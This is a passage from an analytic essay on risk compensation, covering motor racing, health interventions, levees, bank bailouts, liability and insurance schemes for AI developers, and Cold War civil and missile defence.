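Stock-car racing removes many of the complications of ordinary roads. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), cars in NASCAR, the main American series, are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, safety equipment is compulsory and races mostly stop when it rains. Using NASCAR records from 1972 to 1993, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* that drivers became more reckless as cars became safer, but fewer were injured overall, so the offset was partial.

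Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single change, a compulsory restraint that stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Serious injuries to drivers almost ended, according to the account in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, but there were more accidents in each race. Pit crews and spectators, who had no such protection, faced more danger. Like a seat belt, the restraint works only in a crash, yet racing drivers responded to it. A possible explanation from Trammell's model is that a racing driver almost always gains from going faster, while a commuter soon reaches a speed that is fast enough.

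A later study by Andrew Maness of 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013 estimates that when drivers' safety improved by 10%, their recklessness rose by up to 3.8%. If that means a 10% lower chance of injury in each crash and 3.8% more crashes, injuries fall by 6.6% instead of 10%, an offset ratio of about 0.34. The offset may have been larger in Formula One's early years. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in the sport between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

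### Helmets, vaccines and pills

Health researchers have looked for risk compensation many times, often because someone wanted to withhold a protection in case people misused it.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were testing an eye tracker. Some wore it on a bicycle helmet and others on a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in laboratory tests. This is odd for a theory of rational trade-offs, because the helmet gave no protection against those risks. Most studies of actual cyclists have not found this effect. A 2019 systematic review led by Mahsa Esmaeilikia found 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen gave no support to risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the other studies, helmet wearers rode more carefully,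 though perhaps only because careful people buy helmets.

Some parents worried that vaccinating teenagers against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, would encourage them to have sex. A systematic review led by Monica Kasting in 2016 found no evidence of riskier sexual behaviour after vaccination. In 2018 Erin Cook and colleagues compared US states that had passed laws promoting the vaccine with states that hadn't, and didn't find the difference in teenagers' sexual behaviour that parents had feared. Few teenagers were probably avoiding sex because of HPV, so the vaccine gave them little reason to change their behaviour.

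HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents infection, is different because fear of HIV had persuaded many people to use condoms. The British PROUD trial gave PrEP to some gay and bisexual men immediately and made others wait a year. Everyone knew which group they were in, so any change in behaviour would affect the result. There were 9.0 HIV infections per 100 people a year among those who waited and 1.2 among those given PrEP immediately. The offset ratio was therefore at most 1.2/9.0, or 0.13, which assumes PrEP would have prevented every infection if the men had behaved as before.

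PrEP doesn't protect against other infections, however. In 2018 Michael Traeger and colleagues combined the results of studies in which men knew they were taking PrEP. Most of the studies that measured condom use found signs of more sex without condoms, and the odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were about 59% higher after men started the drug. More frequent testing accounts for some of that increase. HIV still fell steeply, but a clinic that counted only HIV would have missed the rise in other infections. *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 article on the PrEP debate, argues that researchers should stop applying the idea of risk compensation to PrEP. The objection has some merit for health policy, since sex with less fear is itself a benefit, but the extra infections should still be counted.

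The behavioural response to Covid-19 masks was small and uneven. In a 2020 review, Eleni Mantzari and colleagues found that people assigned to wear masks in earlier trials didn't wash their hands less, and in some trials washed them more. Youpei Yan and colleagues then found that Americans under mask orders spent 11–24 fewer minutes a day at home. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study of distancing, found that people stand nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection. The study also separates compensation from homeostasis, because someone can stand closer to a masked friend without trying to restore any preferred level of risk.

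### Why studies of naloxone disagree

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. US states passed laws at different times during the 2000s and 2010s to make it easier to obtain, and economists used the differences in timing to test whether easier access encouraged drug use.

In 2018 Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee reported that naloxone access laws had led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths and a 14% rise in the Midwest. A team led by Daniel Rees, also comparing states before and after such laws, had found that they reduced opioid deaths by 9–11%. The first result implies an offset ratio of at least 1, and the second implies hardly any offset.

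The teams disagree partly because they studied different periods. Rees's data covered 1999 to 2014. Doleac and Mukherjee's covered 2010 to 2015, when illegal fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through some regions faster than others. If fentanyl reached a state at about the time its law took effect, researchers could mistake deaths caused by fentanyl for an effect of the law. Doleac and Mukherjee tried to allow for this, but their critics doubted that anyone could do so reliably.

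The laws also varied widely. In 2019 Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell separated the states that let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority from those with weaker laws. In the first group, deaths from opioid overdoses were about a third lower after three years, while the weaker laws had no clear effect. A state that passes a law without getting much naloxone to people gives them little protection to offset. Studies that treat all such laws alike therefore average the effects of very different policies. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by collecting data on belt use as well as belt laws.

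A rise in emergency visits is hard to interpret because someone who would have died at home may now reach hospital, and may overdose again the following year, without having become less careful. A 2022 review led by Wai Chung Tse found no evidence that people given naloxone to keep at home used more opioids as a result. That makes a large change in their behaviour unlikely, although the studies reviewed were mostly small and couldn't detect a change among people who had only heard that naloxone was available.

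### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 lecture reviewing the debate, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions, set out by Vrolix, that make compensation more likely. People must notice the protection. It must affect them, either by making the task easier or making them feel safer. They must have a motive to behave differently, and enough control over their behaviour to do so. Anti-lock brakes in a Munich taxi meet all four conditions, since the driver feels them work, trusts them, earns more by driving faster and has no supervisor in the car. The HPV vaccine does not meet the third, because it doesn't give people a motive to behave differently.

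An AI developer protected by other people's defences meets some of these conditions much better than others.

**Visibility.** A driver learns what new brakes can do on the first wet day. A developer gets no such feedback from a vaccine stockpile unless there is a pandemic, and may not know whether a hospital has installed backup systems. Cyber defence is an exception, because a developer that tests its model's hacking skills against newly patched software can see the attacks fail the same day. Based on visibility alone, developers should respond more to patches than to stockpiles.

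Hardening mostly protects people other than the AI developer taking the risk, whereas brakes protect the driver who chooses the speed. The nearest parallel on the road is a motorist overtaking a cyclist who wears a helmet. Ian Walker cycled in England with and without a helmet and measured how closely about 2,500 vehicles passed him. Drivers passed 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore it, out of a usual gap of 1.2 to 1.3 metres. Jake Olivier replied that a gap of more than a metre was safe either way, and the two still disagree. The study suggests that people can respond to other people's protection, though perhaps only slightly.

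**Motive.** A commuter who drives faster gets home only a few minutes earlier, whereas a developer that releases a model sooner may win customers, investors and talented staff from its rivals. Gan's labs show how strong an incentive the prize for arriving first can be. In this respect developers are like racing drivers, who took more risks even after a change that protected them only in a crash.

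Developers control how long they test a model and when they release it, and few laws currently limit either decision. But they can't speed up at will, because chips, electricity and skilled researchers are scarce. A company short of all three could go faster mainly by cutting its safety work.

Although Hedlund's conditions give no formula for combining these judgements, they suggest that a developer is more likely to compensate for cyber defences it can test than for protection it rarely notices. They also suggest that a developer with a strong motive could compensate even when the personal benefit is weak.

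### From drivers to companies

For most protections, riskier behaviour seems to cancel somewhere between none and half of the expected benefit. Vrolix likewise concludes that changes in behaviour usually reduce a safety gain without eliminating it. Offsets close to 1, where almost all of the benefit is lost, are rare. They appear mainly when the protection improves performance directly, as anti-lock brakes do, or when the people it protects are competing to go faster. Reliable evidence that a protection backfires is even rarer.

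Applying this range to AI developers without adjusting it would be a mistake. Road studies average over millions of drivers who choose more or less independently. If one driver in ten takes enough extra risk to cancel out a new protection and the other nine drive as before, the overall offset is about 0.1. If one of three leading AI developers speeds up, the other two may have to follow or lose customers, even if neither feels any safer. A response that would barely change the average among drivers could therefore spread through the whole AI industry.

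Companies may also fit Peltzman's theory better than people do. Drivers act largely from habit, and many probably never consider how much risk a seat belt removes. A developer's lawyers, security staff and executives discuss such questions before a release. If they conclude that better defences have reduced the company's likely losses, they can bring the release forward by months. They might also conclude that the defences are weaker than they look, whereas an ordinary driver couldn't discover that about an airbag before a crash.

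AI differs most from these cases in the harms that the protection doesn't cover. Extra speed on the road endangers pedestrians, and extra sex without condoms among people on PrEP spreads chlamydia, but researchers can count both harms and compare them with the lives saved, which they can't do for AI takeovers. In the earlier example of a resilience programme, an offset against misuse that would be ordinary on the roads was large enough to make takeover more likely.

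## Levees, bank rescues and public backstops for AI companies

One party often provides public protection while others decide how much risk to take, unlike with seat belts and brakes. After a government builds a levee, thousands of landowners, builders and town councils decide how much to build behind it. Bankers likewise decide how much risk to take with deposits that the government insures. AI is closer to these cases than to driving, because governments and charities pay for much of the hardening while companies decide how fast to develop it.

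### Building behind levees

The US government committed itself to flood control in 1936 and built levees and dams on many rivers. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White argued that levees encouraged people to settle on land that a big enough flood would still reach. He wanted governments to consider zoning, flood-resistant buildings and insurance as well.

In the late 1950s a team led by White checked the results of the country's spending on flood protection. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the country had spent $4 billion in 21 years, but average annual losses had kept rising about as quickly as before. Some developers began building as soon as the government announced a flood protection project.

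Rising losses alone don't prove White's point, since the country was also getting richer and more crowded. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) provides better evidence by comparing areas that got new levees with areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50%, and some of the effect lasted for decades.

That much extra building does not necessarily cancel the protection. Suppose a levee stops all but the largest floods, which damage each house more because they are deeper.

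| | No levee | Levee, same houses | Levee, more houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of a flood each year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Damage per house | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average loss a year | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Loss in a single flood | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |

The extra houses cancel a third of the expected benefit, and the levee would reduce the average loss until the town had 2,500 houses. But a flood that gets past the levee now does three times as much damage as a flood did before the levee was built.

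New Orleans followed this pattern for three centuries, according to *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007). Each improvement in flood protection reduced the damage from ordinary floods but increased the potential damage from a rare one. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, a larger levee system doubled the protected area, and suburbs spread across it. When Katrina struck in August 2005, major floodwalls failed and water covered about 80% of the city. About 1,570 people from Louisiana died, most of them residents of New Orleans, and Kates and colleagues put the city's losses at $40–50 billion.

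Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, called this the safe development paradox, because the federal government had greatly increased the potential for a catastrophe by making dangerous places safer. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes Burby's finding that existing buildings accounted for only 21% of the benefits that justified the levee project. Planners expected the other 79% to come from new development.

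But that 79% was a forecast, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, later doubted it. Its *Lake Pontchartrain, La., and Vicinity* (1983) reports little evidence of significant benefits from attracting or intensifying development, mainly because there was hardly any safer land nearby. Many people who moved in behind the levees might otherwise have built somewhere just as exposed. Faulty engineering also contributed to the disaster, since some floodwalls collapsed before the water reached their tops. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Hurricane Katrina and the Perversity Thesis* warns that claims that protection backfires usually sound plausible but are rarely supported by close study.

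The levees may also have been worth having despite the losses. Ezra Boyd, a geographer at Louisiana State University, found that the economic gains from development near water exceed the losses from floods (Insurance Journal, *Flooding Control Costs Are Outweighed by Regional Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, 2010). Char Jabbar, a village in what is now Bangladesh, is a clearer case of failure. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* reports that new levees attracted many settlers there after 1964. In 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died.

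Governments can make the problem worse by relaxing their rules once a levee is finished. Larry Buss, an Army Corps official, explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that floodplain management ends behind any levee that meets the national flood insurance programme's standard. Builders can then treat the land as if it were no longer a floodplain. Local governments had little interest in stopping them. Burby noted that New Orleans's last city plan before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

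*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* used about 70 years of land records for thousands of American levee systems. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more behind it than in the surrounding county, but this effect later reversed, probably because of stricter flood laws. If AI is similar, the extent to which riskier development offsets the benefits of stronger hospitals and power grids will depend partly on whether governments keep their rules for AI developers after making those improvements.

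### Deposit insurance and bank rescues

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay people's savings if their bank fails. It prevents panics, in which depositors who fear their bank will fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. But insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, so a reckless bank can attract savings almost as cheaply as a careful one.

*How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) examines 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries. From 2004 to 2006, before the global financial crisis, banks were riskier in countries with generous safety nets. During the crisis, from 2007 to 2009, banks were safer in countries with deposit insurance. The harm in the calm years outweighed the benefit in the crisis. In a summary for the World Bank, the economists add that good supervision reduced the extra risk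 in normal times and strengthened the insurance's stabilising effect in the crisis.

Countries with generous insurance may differ from others in many ways, so evidence from within one country is more convincing. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied German banks between 1995 and 2006. Because regional politics helped determine which banks got rescued but had no connection with how risky a bank was, they could use it to separate the effect of expecting a rescue from the effect of already being in trouble. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of a rescue raised a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. Warnings from supervisors didn't reduce this extra risk, but action against a bank's managers did.

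German savings banks had public guarantees until the European Commission objected that these gave them an unfair advantage. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* shows that the banks took less risk once they lost the guarantees.

The prospect of a rescue can change how bankers behave by affecting their lenders, even if the bankers themselves feel no safer. *TARP and market discipline* (Forssbæck and Nielsen, 2016) examined the interest that 123 American bank holding companies paid on debt that would be among the last to be repaid if the bank failed. Lenders charged risky banks more, but the difference shrank when a rescue became more likely. A bank that expects to pay nearly the same rate however much risk it takes has less reason to be careful.

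Some studies found that deposit insurance had little effect on risk-taking, or even reduced it. Gordon Karels and Christine McClatchey found no increase in risk-taking by American credit unions after they adopted deposit insurance in the 1970s. Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found that explicit deposit insurance led European banks to take less risk in the 1990s. Lenders had previously assumed that the state would rescue everyone. A written promise to small savers implied that large lenders might lose their money, so large lenders started paying attention to the banks' risks. A vague expectation of rescue can therefore encourage more risk-taking than a limited guarantee.

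Competition may explain some of the disagreement. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that deposit insurance had caused few problems in the United States while banks had valuable licences to protect. Once more competitors entered the market, the licences lost value and banks took more risks. Similarly, a leading AI developer with a profitable business has more to lose than one that is running out of money, so the same promise of a rescue may encourage it to take fewer additional risks.

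Guarantees can also affect companies they don't cover. In 2011 Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found that competitors of protected banks took much more risk, while the protected banks themselves didn't take more unless they were publicly owned. A protected bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its rivals, which then earn less profit and have less to lose if they fail. If AI developers react in the same way, a promise to rescue one of them could make the others hurry.

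### Three backstops for AI companies

People use the word "backstop" for several kinds of public support for AI. One is financial support for a company that seems too important to fail, which a government could lend to, guarantee the debts of, or rescue when it can't pay, even if its only mistake was building too many data centres. This support directly affects the pace of AI development, because a company that can borrow cheaply can buy more chips.

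A government could also protect AI developers from the cost of a disaster, either by capping what they owe victims or by agreeing to pay the victims itself. Neither measure reduces the harm from the accident, though victims may be paid sooner.

The third is hardening, which improves society's general ability to absorb harm and sends no money to the developer. It is the only one of the three that directly reduces harm, so it is the only one whose protective benefit can be offset by extra risk-taking. When a company takes more risk because of a rescue fund or a liability cap, there is no direct reduction in harm to balance the added danger.

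The difference mattered in November 2025, when OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over eight years. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She described a federal "backstop" or guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed.

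Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made bad decisions. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In an earlier interview, he had called the government the likely insurer of last resort for AI. He now said he had meant in a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and that governments shouldn't write insurance policies for AI companies. Within two days the dispute had covered all three backstops, and OpenAI had rejected only some of them.

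Investors may still expect a rescue despite the denials. The US government let Lehman Brothers fail in 2008, but this didn't convince markets that rescues had become less likely, because the government soon rescued other firms. Sacks's argument would also be weaker if all five developers got into trouble together, for example after a collapse in AI investment.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting government help. This help can go beyond bailouts. If a developer's AI agents shut down a power grid, the government might send emergency teams, compensate the victims and later offer the company contracts to help it recover. Trout thinks such help is becoming more likely because American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security. But he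 points out that a disaster could instead provoke harsh regulation. A developer will be more careful if it expects to lose its right to operate than if it expects government help.

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, as long as the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Under such a law, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe the victims nothing. Anthropic opposed the bill.

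### How the company's share of the loss changes its launch

Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide how long to test it. Each month of delay costs it $20 million in profit. If the model causes an accident, other people lose $10 billion.

| Testing before launch | Cost of delay | Chance of an accident | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000 million |
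| 3 months | $60 million | 5% | $500 million |
| 6 months | $120 million | 2.5% | $250 million |
| 12 months | $240 million | 1% | $100 million |

The company chooses the testing period with the lowest total of delay costs and its share of the expected loss. If it pays 20% of the loss, launching at once costs it $200 million. Three months of testing costs $160 million, made up of $60 million for the delay and $100 million for its share of the loss. Six months costs $170 million, so the company tests for three months.

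Now suppose hardening halves the damage from any accident to $5 billion.

| Share the company pays | Testing without hardening | Expected loss | Testing with hardening | Expected loss | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | $100 million | 6 months | $125 million | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3 months | $500 million | None | $500 million | 1 |
| 5% | None | $1,000 million | None | $500 million | 0 |

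The company that pays 5% wouldn't have tested its model even without hardening, so its behaviour doesn't change and the protection works in full. The company that pays everything halves its testing, and its expected harm rises. It is still by far the safest of the three, and the combined cost of harm and delay falls from $340 million to $245 million. But it gives up six months of testing that might have found dangers hardening doesn't protect against.

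Raising the company's share of the loss from 5% to 20% would halve the expected loss, just as hardening does. Doing both would reduce it no further, because a company that pays 20% stops testing once hardening halves the damage. The company will test for three months only if it pays more than 12% of the loss without hardening, or more than 24% with it. A government that halves the damage must therefore double the company's share to keep it equally careful.

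This changes if the company's share is a fixed sum. A company that can pay at most $2 billion bears 20% of a $10 billion accident. If hardening cuts the damage to $5 billion, the company still pays $2 billion, so it still tests for three months. The expected loss falls to $250 million and there is no offset. (Hardening that made accidents less frequent, instead of less damaging, would reduce the company's expected bill and so its testing.)

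Real companies could be in any of these positions, depending on the size of the disaster. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina's damage and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. A company with $20 billion to lose would bear 16% of Katrina's damage and about 0.1% of the cost of Covid-19. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to respond to hardening against medium-sized accidents, but very little to respond to hardening against a pandemic.

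### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million.

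In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident used up one operator's insurance, the owners of all large reactors would contribute, at first up to $5 million per reactor. By 1982 there were 80 large reactors. Their $400 million, together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, covered the whole $560 million, and the government's promise to commercial plants ended. Trout attributes the change to concern about charity hazard.

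The arrangement still exists, with larger sums. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and contributions from all the reactors would bring the total to about $16 billion. If an accident costs more, Congress has promised only to consider what to do. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion. The whole American industry would be liable for less than a tenth of a loss that size.

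It is hard to tell whether the cap has made reactors more dangerous. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened while the operator was insured and its liability was capped, but the operator had other reasons to avoid an accident. Reactor operators need a licence, which a regulator can take away, and an accident can ruin the reactor. Insurers paid about $71 million to people affected by the meltdown, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion. An AI developer usually has no loss equivalent to a ruined reactor, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital still works afterwards.

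The Three Mile Island accident changed the industry more than the shared payments had. Operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer later began using the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, backed by the threat of government action. He thinks AI developers face the same shared danger to their reputations and could organise before an accident instead of after one.

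### Insurance and shared liability for AI developers

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it can still make a company more careful if its victims would otherwise have borne most of the losses. In the example, the company that pays 5% has no reason to buy $10 billion of cover. If a law forced it to, a fair premium would be $1 billion for an untested model and $100 million after a year's testing, so the company would choose to test for a year. But this works only if the insurer can see how much testing the company has done, because developers who all paid the same premium would save nothing by testing.

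Governments have often failed to charge according to risk. The US terrorism insurance programme and Price-Anderson both charge essentially flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful. Private insurers have failed too, by underpricing risks to win customers or by rewarding companies for filling in checklists. But Texas got oil and gas companies to behave better by making them post bonds, which work much like insurance, to cover the cost of abandoned wells. Judson Boomhower found that many small producers left the industry and that the wells caused less environmental damage.

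Trout expects insurers to work hardest at prevention when a single claim could ruin them. An insurer with thousands of small claims can wait for the data and adjust its prices, but one that covers a few developers for billions of dollars can't safely learn that way. He therefore proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophic accidents through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would then be checking itself. Trout is less concerned with ordinary AI errors because customers already punish developers for them. He works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research.

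The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a related argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A safety auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer risks its own capital on its judgement. Both proposals need insurers who can estimate a risk with no claims history. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government should require insurers to estimate their losses from severe AI scenarios, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

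Friedman proposes making developers insure one another. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay, the others would cover the rest, each in proportion to a measure of its own riskiness, such as the computing power it used. This would make more money available for victims and give each developer a reason to watch its rivals. Developers might share safety research, or agree on common standards if Congress exempted them from competition law.

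A reckless developer might welcome this, because its rivals would pay for its mistakes. Friedman replies that they would start paying only after the developer had exhausted its own money, so it would lose as much as it does now. He also argues that moral hazard already exists because developers can't pay for the harm they cause, which leaves the public to bear the cost. Under his proposal, the cost would fall instead on rivals, who understand the danger and can put pressure on the culprit. However, he worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or deliver its technology to someone worse. He would therefore consider letting the shared payments begin earlier, which would bring back some of the moral hazard.

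The threat of sharing the bill for a disaster may not be enough to change AI developers' behaviour. Reactor owners faced that threat from 1975 but began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island. Trout suggests that payments due only after a disaster were too remote to influence them. Annual premiums would be harder for developers to ignore.

None of these schemes can collect money after an AI takeover, and Trout accepts that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction. Weil has proposed that courts charge for such risks earlier. If a developer caused a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers premiums for uninsurable AI risks, which would work as a tax on risk, and spend the money on safety. Either charge could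 keep a developer cautious even after hardening had reduced its other liabilities, but a court or an official would first have to estimate the likelihood of a takeover.

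## Whether civil defence and missile defence made nuclear war more thinkable

From the 1950s to the 1980s, strategists, scientists and politicians argued over whether protecting a country's people from nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the two sides. Supporters thought civil defence (shelters, warnings and evacuation plans) would help deter an attack by making American retaliation more credible. Opponents thought it would increase the risk of nuclear war by persuading people that such a war was "survivable" instead of "unthinkable".

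### Kahn, Kennedy and the shelters

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known case for shelters in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He argued that "disasters come in very different sizes" (quoted by the Hoover Institution) and that preparation could make them smaller. He was disputing a common assumption that any nuclear war would end civilisation. One of his tables ranged from 2 million deaths, with economic recovery taking one year, to 160 million deaths, with recovery taking 100 years.

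Kahn also had a strategic reason for wanting shelters. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, separated deterring a direct attack on the United States from using nuclear threats to deter other extreme provocations, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. A president who expects to lose half the population can still credibly promise to retaliate for a direct attack, but not to start a nuclear war to defend Western Europe. Shelters would make that second threat easier to believe. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, quotes Kahn's view that America's allies also had to believe they could survive such a war, or they would find the threat too dangerous to live with. Kahn therefore wanted shelters to make leaders bolder, at least in moderation, which was the effect critics warned about.

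In a speech to Congress in May 1961, President Kennedy argued for shelters on narrower grounds (Kennedy, 1961). He said that civil defence wasn't needed to deter an attack if American retaliation was strong enough, and couldn't make up for retaliation that was too weak. He wanted it as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. Two months later, during the Berlin crisis, he asked for shelter money and more troops in the same televised speech. Soviet leaders could reasonably have taken the shelter request as a sign of resolve, which was closer to Kahn's purpose than to insurance.

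Kennedy proposed to stock existing shelters, subsidise shelters in new buildings and build separate ones where people still had none. Congress authorised only the first step, according to the study on Atomic Archive. The full programme would have protected people mainly from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts away from an explosion, because blast-proof shelters cost too much. In November 1961 nearly 200 academics, mostly from the Boston area, argued in an open letter to Kennedy that such shelters would save few people and might make the country more willing to accept a war.

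Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the federal emergency agency, finds that Congress accepted civil defence as insurance but never funded much of it. In 1978 President Carter declared civil defence part of the strategic balance with the Soviet Union. Congress responded by providing $100 million, the lowest amount yet when adjusted for inflation.

### McNamara's argument against missile defence

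Shelters reduce the damage when a warhead hits, whereas an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot it down first. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had to decide whether to build one too.

In *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara said the United States prevented war by being able to destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. It kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and he estimated that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defence against those weapons would threaten this deterrent, so the United States would respond. McNamara said the Soviets would also respond to a heavy American ABM system, by increasing their offensive forces to "cancel out our defensive advantage" (quoted in University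 of Toronto, *18 September 1967*).

Suppose one side needs 400 warheads to reach their targets, and the other builds a defence that stops three in four. The attacker then deploys 1,600. If the defence works as designed, 400 still get through, and the defender is as vulnerable as before despite the expense, an offset ratio of 1. If the defence fails, all 1,600 arrive, so building it has increased the damage from its failure, as happens when people build houses behind a levee.

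Glenn Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a study he led as an air force general. The study concluded that whatever the United States spent on limiting damage, the Soviets could spend less and overwhelm those measures with a larger attack.

McNamara had made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. A few months earlier, Kosygin had told reporters that defensive systems save lives and don't cause arms races, which many people today would find a more natural view than McNamara's.

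McNamara then used the San Francisco speech to announce a missile defence anyway. The press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* put the cost of this "thin" system against China's few missiles at $5 billion. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, first published in 1972, Halperin (2011) calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looks to domestic and bureaucratic politics for an explanation. A RAND expert told Time that the system was mainly leverage for negotiations.

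Five years later, in 1972, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which let each build defences at two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The United States ran its only site, in North Dakota, for a few months. The treaty gives some support to the view that protection leads to restraint, because each side had a defence programme to trade away, but the leaders agreed to give up most of that protection.

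### Evacuation and Star Wars

From the mid-1970s, American officials planned to move people from cities to rural areas during a crisis, a policy they called crisis relocation. In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on evacuation plans, shelters and related measures. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that the real danger was the Soviets' much larger programme, since they might come to believe they could survive an American counterattack. It argued that similar programmes on both sides would make war less likely, and would save tens of millions of Americans if war came.

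Critics thought officials took limited nuclear war seriously only because they underestimated the damage, an argument the Cato Institute published at length. One official, T. K. Jones, made this easy to believe. In a 1977 study for Boeing, cited in the congressional study on Atomic Archive, he estimated that an American attack would kill 27% of the Soviet population if city dwellers walked for a day into the countryside and stayed in the open, and 4% if they dug simple shelters there. By 1982 Jones worked in the Pentagon, and the journalist Robert Scheer reported his view that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels to go around. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and many other local governments refused to plan evacuations, and the federal agency abandoned crisis relocation in 1985.

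In March 1983 Reagan had also launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on intercepting missiles, partly from space. Critics repeated McNamara's argument and added another. A partial defence couldn't stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. It would therefore help most the side that attacked first, and in a crisis each side would know this. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, proposed in 1985 that the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and if expanding it cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat it. No SDI design met both conditions, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993.

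People on both sides of these disputes often conflated three claims: that protection makes leaders bolder, that it provokes the adversary, and that it makes the public complacent. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

### Did leaders become bolder?

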